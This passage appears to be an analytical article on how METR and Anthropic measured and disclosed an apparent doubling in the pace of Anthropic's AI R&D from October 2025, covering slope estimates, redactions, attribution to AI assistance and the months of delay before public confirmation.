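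The threshold doesn't identify the cause of an acceleration either. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for extra precautions whatever caused it, because it brings other dangers sooner, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. This is a good reason to act on an unexplained acceleration, but a government would still need to know the cause to predict what happens next. Progress is more likely to keep accelerating if AI is causing the acceleration than if it came from a company's single large purchase of chips.

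The rule also measures the effects of past research, since a model's gain over its predecessor comes from work done before that model existed. If a model crosses the threshold, the company can already use it to develop the next one, and progress may then be even faster. Anterola and colleagues consider this acceptable for a minimum standard, but it makes the rule a poor early warning. They suggest that outside auditors may need access to models before release. That would remove the delay between training and publication, but the auditors would still be measuring the results of research done with older models.

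## The acceleration reported at Anthropic since October 2025

Anthropic's 2026 statements make it possible to compare these expected delays with a real one. METR now estimates that the company's models began to improve faster in October 2025. Four months later, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low.

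METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

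Another of METR's criticisms, more relevant to what followed, was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. As METR noted, Anthropic was already monitoring itself for signs of acceleration, but it hadn't made the underlying data public.

### Mythos Preview and the spring debate

The first public sign of a change came in April, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview and analysed the slope of its AECI scores. According to hugobowne, Anthropic built this index by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding its own tests. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few test results link the two sources, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's ECI scores.

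Mythos scored well above the old trend. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that company revenues seemed to be accelerating too. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early 2026 was on course for eightfold growth. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases. If OpenAI starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

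Interpretations of the Mythos score also differed. On the AECI, the model appeared to represent six months of progress in 2.2 months, according to Todd, while outside observers thought it was on trend on Epoch AI's index. A commenter replied that both readings used the same AECI scores. If so, the two sides disagreed about which trend line to draw through them.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its human researchers and kept the details private. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored in line with the trend from before Mythos. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, so its high score could have been a one-time gain from greater size. At that point the public had evidence that one model was unusually good, but little evidence that the slope had changed lastingly.

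### The August report and its private version

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. It covered events only up to 15 July, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes this rating as noticeably less confident than before and notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning they had become too easy to measure further gains.

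*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite about the factor of two. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

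The wording mattered because Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one. Factors of 1.97 and 2.03 fall on opposite sides of that threshold, but no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart.

Readers of the public report learned of this criticism almost three months later, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

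Meanwhile, Anthropic had given its own figures in two system cards, the technical documents that accompany its new models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

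METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR published their main findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as the review came out.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of code output. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. METR depends on donations and takes no payment for such work, though KSL notes that AI companies give METR access to their models.

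The main statistical result is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The table compares this slope ratio with estimates based on other choices.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
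| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to fit, as Brinsa points out, and about the distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumed distribution alone moves the estimate across almost the whole range from no acceleration to a tripling, and METR found that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. The scaling objection to the 2024 break therefore applies here too. The figure of 1.4 comes from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

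METR's overall judgement compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. Most of the staff on the project agreed that the pace had roughly doubled, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR therefore had no obvious reason to interpret the evidence in favour of a high figure.

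METR also lists reasons it might be wrong, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the acceleration if automating further research tasks is still adding to it.

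Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept full control of its conclusions and could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, but it couldn't show that material to readers. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

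Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement carries some weight because he has seen the evidence, but it isn't independent confirmation, since his own company supplied the data.

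### What the unreleased models added

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's codenames for them. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when each became available to most employees.

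These models raised the estimate by 0.2 and also provided the post-Mythos data needed to tell a one-off jump from a change in slope. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate.

Suppose the AECI had been rising by 15 points a year. The table shows how many points it would gain after October 2025 in three cases. In the first, a larger model adds a one-time jump of 7.5 points by April 2026 and the slope doesn't change. In the second, there is no jump and the slope doubles in October 2025. In the third, the same jump comes by April 2026 and the slope is 1.63 times the old one from then on.

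| Date | Jump only | Doubled slope | Jump, then a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| July 2026 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| October 2026 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 27.2 |

A score from April fits all three cases equally well. By October, the index is 7.5 points lower with a jump alone than with a doubled slope. That gap is five times the typical scatter of 1.5 points assumed in the earlier delay calculations, so models from the summer and autumn of 2026 provide far more evidence about the slope than Mythos did.

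The third case, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, is harder to rule out because it stays within three points of the doubled slope. It comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post with redrawn versions of METR's chart. In dprkay's view, METR's data fit this case quite well but count against a jump alone. As dprkay also notes, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the new rate of about 29 points a year, that difference is three weeks of progress. Much of the extra evidence may therefore come from Model 4, and a slope that depends heavily on one recent model could easily shift when the next one arrives.

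### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it considers this share very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's added help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9. Without that help, the pace would have risen by only 20% of 0.9, to 1.18 times its old value, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

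| Pace relative to the earlier pace | AI caused 20% of the increase | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| 3.0 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

The figures leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, so the full effect is somewhat larger. They also show that Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "around twice" can both be right, because Anthropic compared its pace with what it would achieve without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's past pace. The 1.6 also falls between the speed-ups implied by Kwa's reading of Anthropic's code output (1.8) and Rush's (1.3).

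METR's interviews with Anthropic staff support some effect from AI but don't establish its size. One researcher said that staff now try far more ideas, whereas they used to skip some because setting up a single experiment took a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. They also said that AI mainly assists people and that its autonomous contributions are only beginning to appear.

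Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a 12-fold gain in labour would make progress almost four times as fast, while a 1.6-fold speed-up needs only about a 2.4-fold gain. Staff may be exaggerating, or they may be much faster at tasks that don't hold back the company's research.

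If AI's contribution grew during the year, as METR's account of the timing suggests, the overall pace could have stayed at 1.9 times the old one only if the other causes faded at about the same rate. That is possible but would be a coincidence. The pace may instead have risen over the year, with the fitted line showing only the average. If it climbed steadily from 1.5 to 2.3 times the old rate, scores would never be more than 1.5 points away from a straight line with a ratio of 1.9. That is within the normal scatter, so the AECI data can't distinguish a constant pace from a rising one. The difference matters for forecasts because, if the pace rose, it would already be well above the average.

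METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

### One doubling for each laboratory

The most specific challenge to METR's attribution came from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread that began that year and continued after METR's report came out. The argument starts from the 2024 break in the ECI frontier, which researchers usually link to reasoning models. When nostalgebraist looked at each laboratory separately, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed none. OpenAI's models then overtook the rest, so for a while the industry's frontier was nearly the same as OpenAI's.

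Anthropic's slope on the public ECI roughly doubled in late 2025, a change nostalgebraist can see without the AECI or any internal models. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic's slope had been slightly steeper before either break, so after its own break it improved faster than OpenAI and caught up. Anthropic may have sped up simply because it began large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI, in which case coding agents are not needed to explain the change.

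Some of Epoch AI's data fit this account. Its table lists the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best non-reasoning models at the time, and non-reasoning models stayed close to the old frontier trend. Anthropic was thus setting records with the older kind of model while OpenAI had begun to improve along a steeper trend.

As nostalgebraist observes, the industry-wide frontier has also stayed near its post-2024 slope of about 15 points a year. If AI assistance had doubled the pace everywhere, that slope would have doubled again, to about 30. METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other laboratories' models, which is consistent with an acceleration mainly at Anthropic.

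Anthropic could have sped up even though the frontier advanced at a steady pace, since a company that is catching up can accelerate without changing the record. The reverse happens in the revenue figures, where the total accelerates while each company keeps its own pace. But OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, so if coding agents nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, a similar speedup should eventually appear at OpenAI. Public scores might not show it yet, because they leave out OpenAI's unreleased models, and METR had no comparable access at OpenAI.

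METR's finding about compute does not answer the objection, because a company can move compute from initial training to reasoning training without increasing the total any faster than before. METR accepts part of the objection, though. It thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025 and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

Late reasoning training explains the start of the acceleration better than its later course. Anthropic rated still under 1% of its work as AL4, the level at which AI leads the research, in February 2026, so AI-led work can't have caused much of a break four months earlier. Coding assistance might have contributed more. But the AL4 share reached 26% by August, and it would be surprising if that had no effect on the pace. METR's division of the year into two phases is therefore plausible, though the 80% figure deserves much less weight than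 the slope ratio because readers can't check the evidence for it.

Further data could help distinguish the explanations. If the cause was the late arrival of reasoning training, the slope should rise only once, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the new slope could then hold for two years. A steady pace at Anthropic through 2027 would therefore not settle the question. A further rise in Anthropic's slope, or a second break at OpenAI without a new training method, would be evidence that AI is the cause.

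Such changes may become harder to measure. On 20 November, METR followed its assessment with evidence from tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Thirteen months from break to confirmation

About 13 months passed between the estimated break and METR's public confirmation of it. The table counts from the start of October 2025.

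| Date | What Anthropic or the public knew | Months after the break |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The public learned that Mythos was above trend | 6 |
| 15 July 2026 | The data for the August report ended; Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2 | 9.5 |
| 14 August 2026 | The public learned that the factor was "not yet" 2 | 10.5 |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 | 12 |
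| 5 November 2026 | METR published its estimate of 1.9 | 13 |

Some delay was unavoidable, since confirming a slope ratio of 1.9 takes about four months under the assumptions used earlier for the ECI. Even Anthropic probably needed longer, because it had only about a year and a half of data for the earlier trend and because Mythos looked like a possible one-off jump until later models came out.

It is reasonable to attribute the nine and a half months up to mid-July mainly to statistics, because by then Anthropic had data that supported a central estimate close to two. The remaining three and a half months went mostly to disclosure, including the time Anthropic took to write its report and METR took to investigate.

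Models 3 and 4 finished training after mid-July, so METR's case for a lasting change in slope was stronger in November than it could have been in summer. If Anthropic had published each model's AECI score as soon as most employees could use the model, outsiders might have reached METR's estimate of the slope one to three months earlier. The public delay would also have been longer without METR's access, because a single jump could still explain the data from the released models alone.

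These 13 months apply only to the change in slope. METR's judgement about the cause is public, but the main evidence for it is not. In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety commitments. He also defended withholding exactly what is driving the speed-up, which outsiders would need to know to judge METR's 80% figure.
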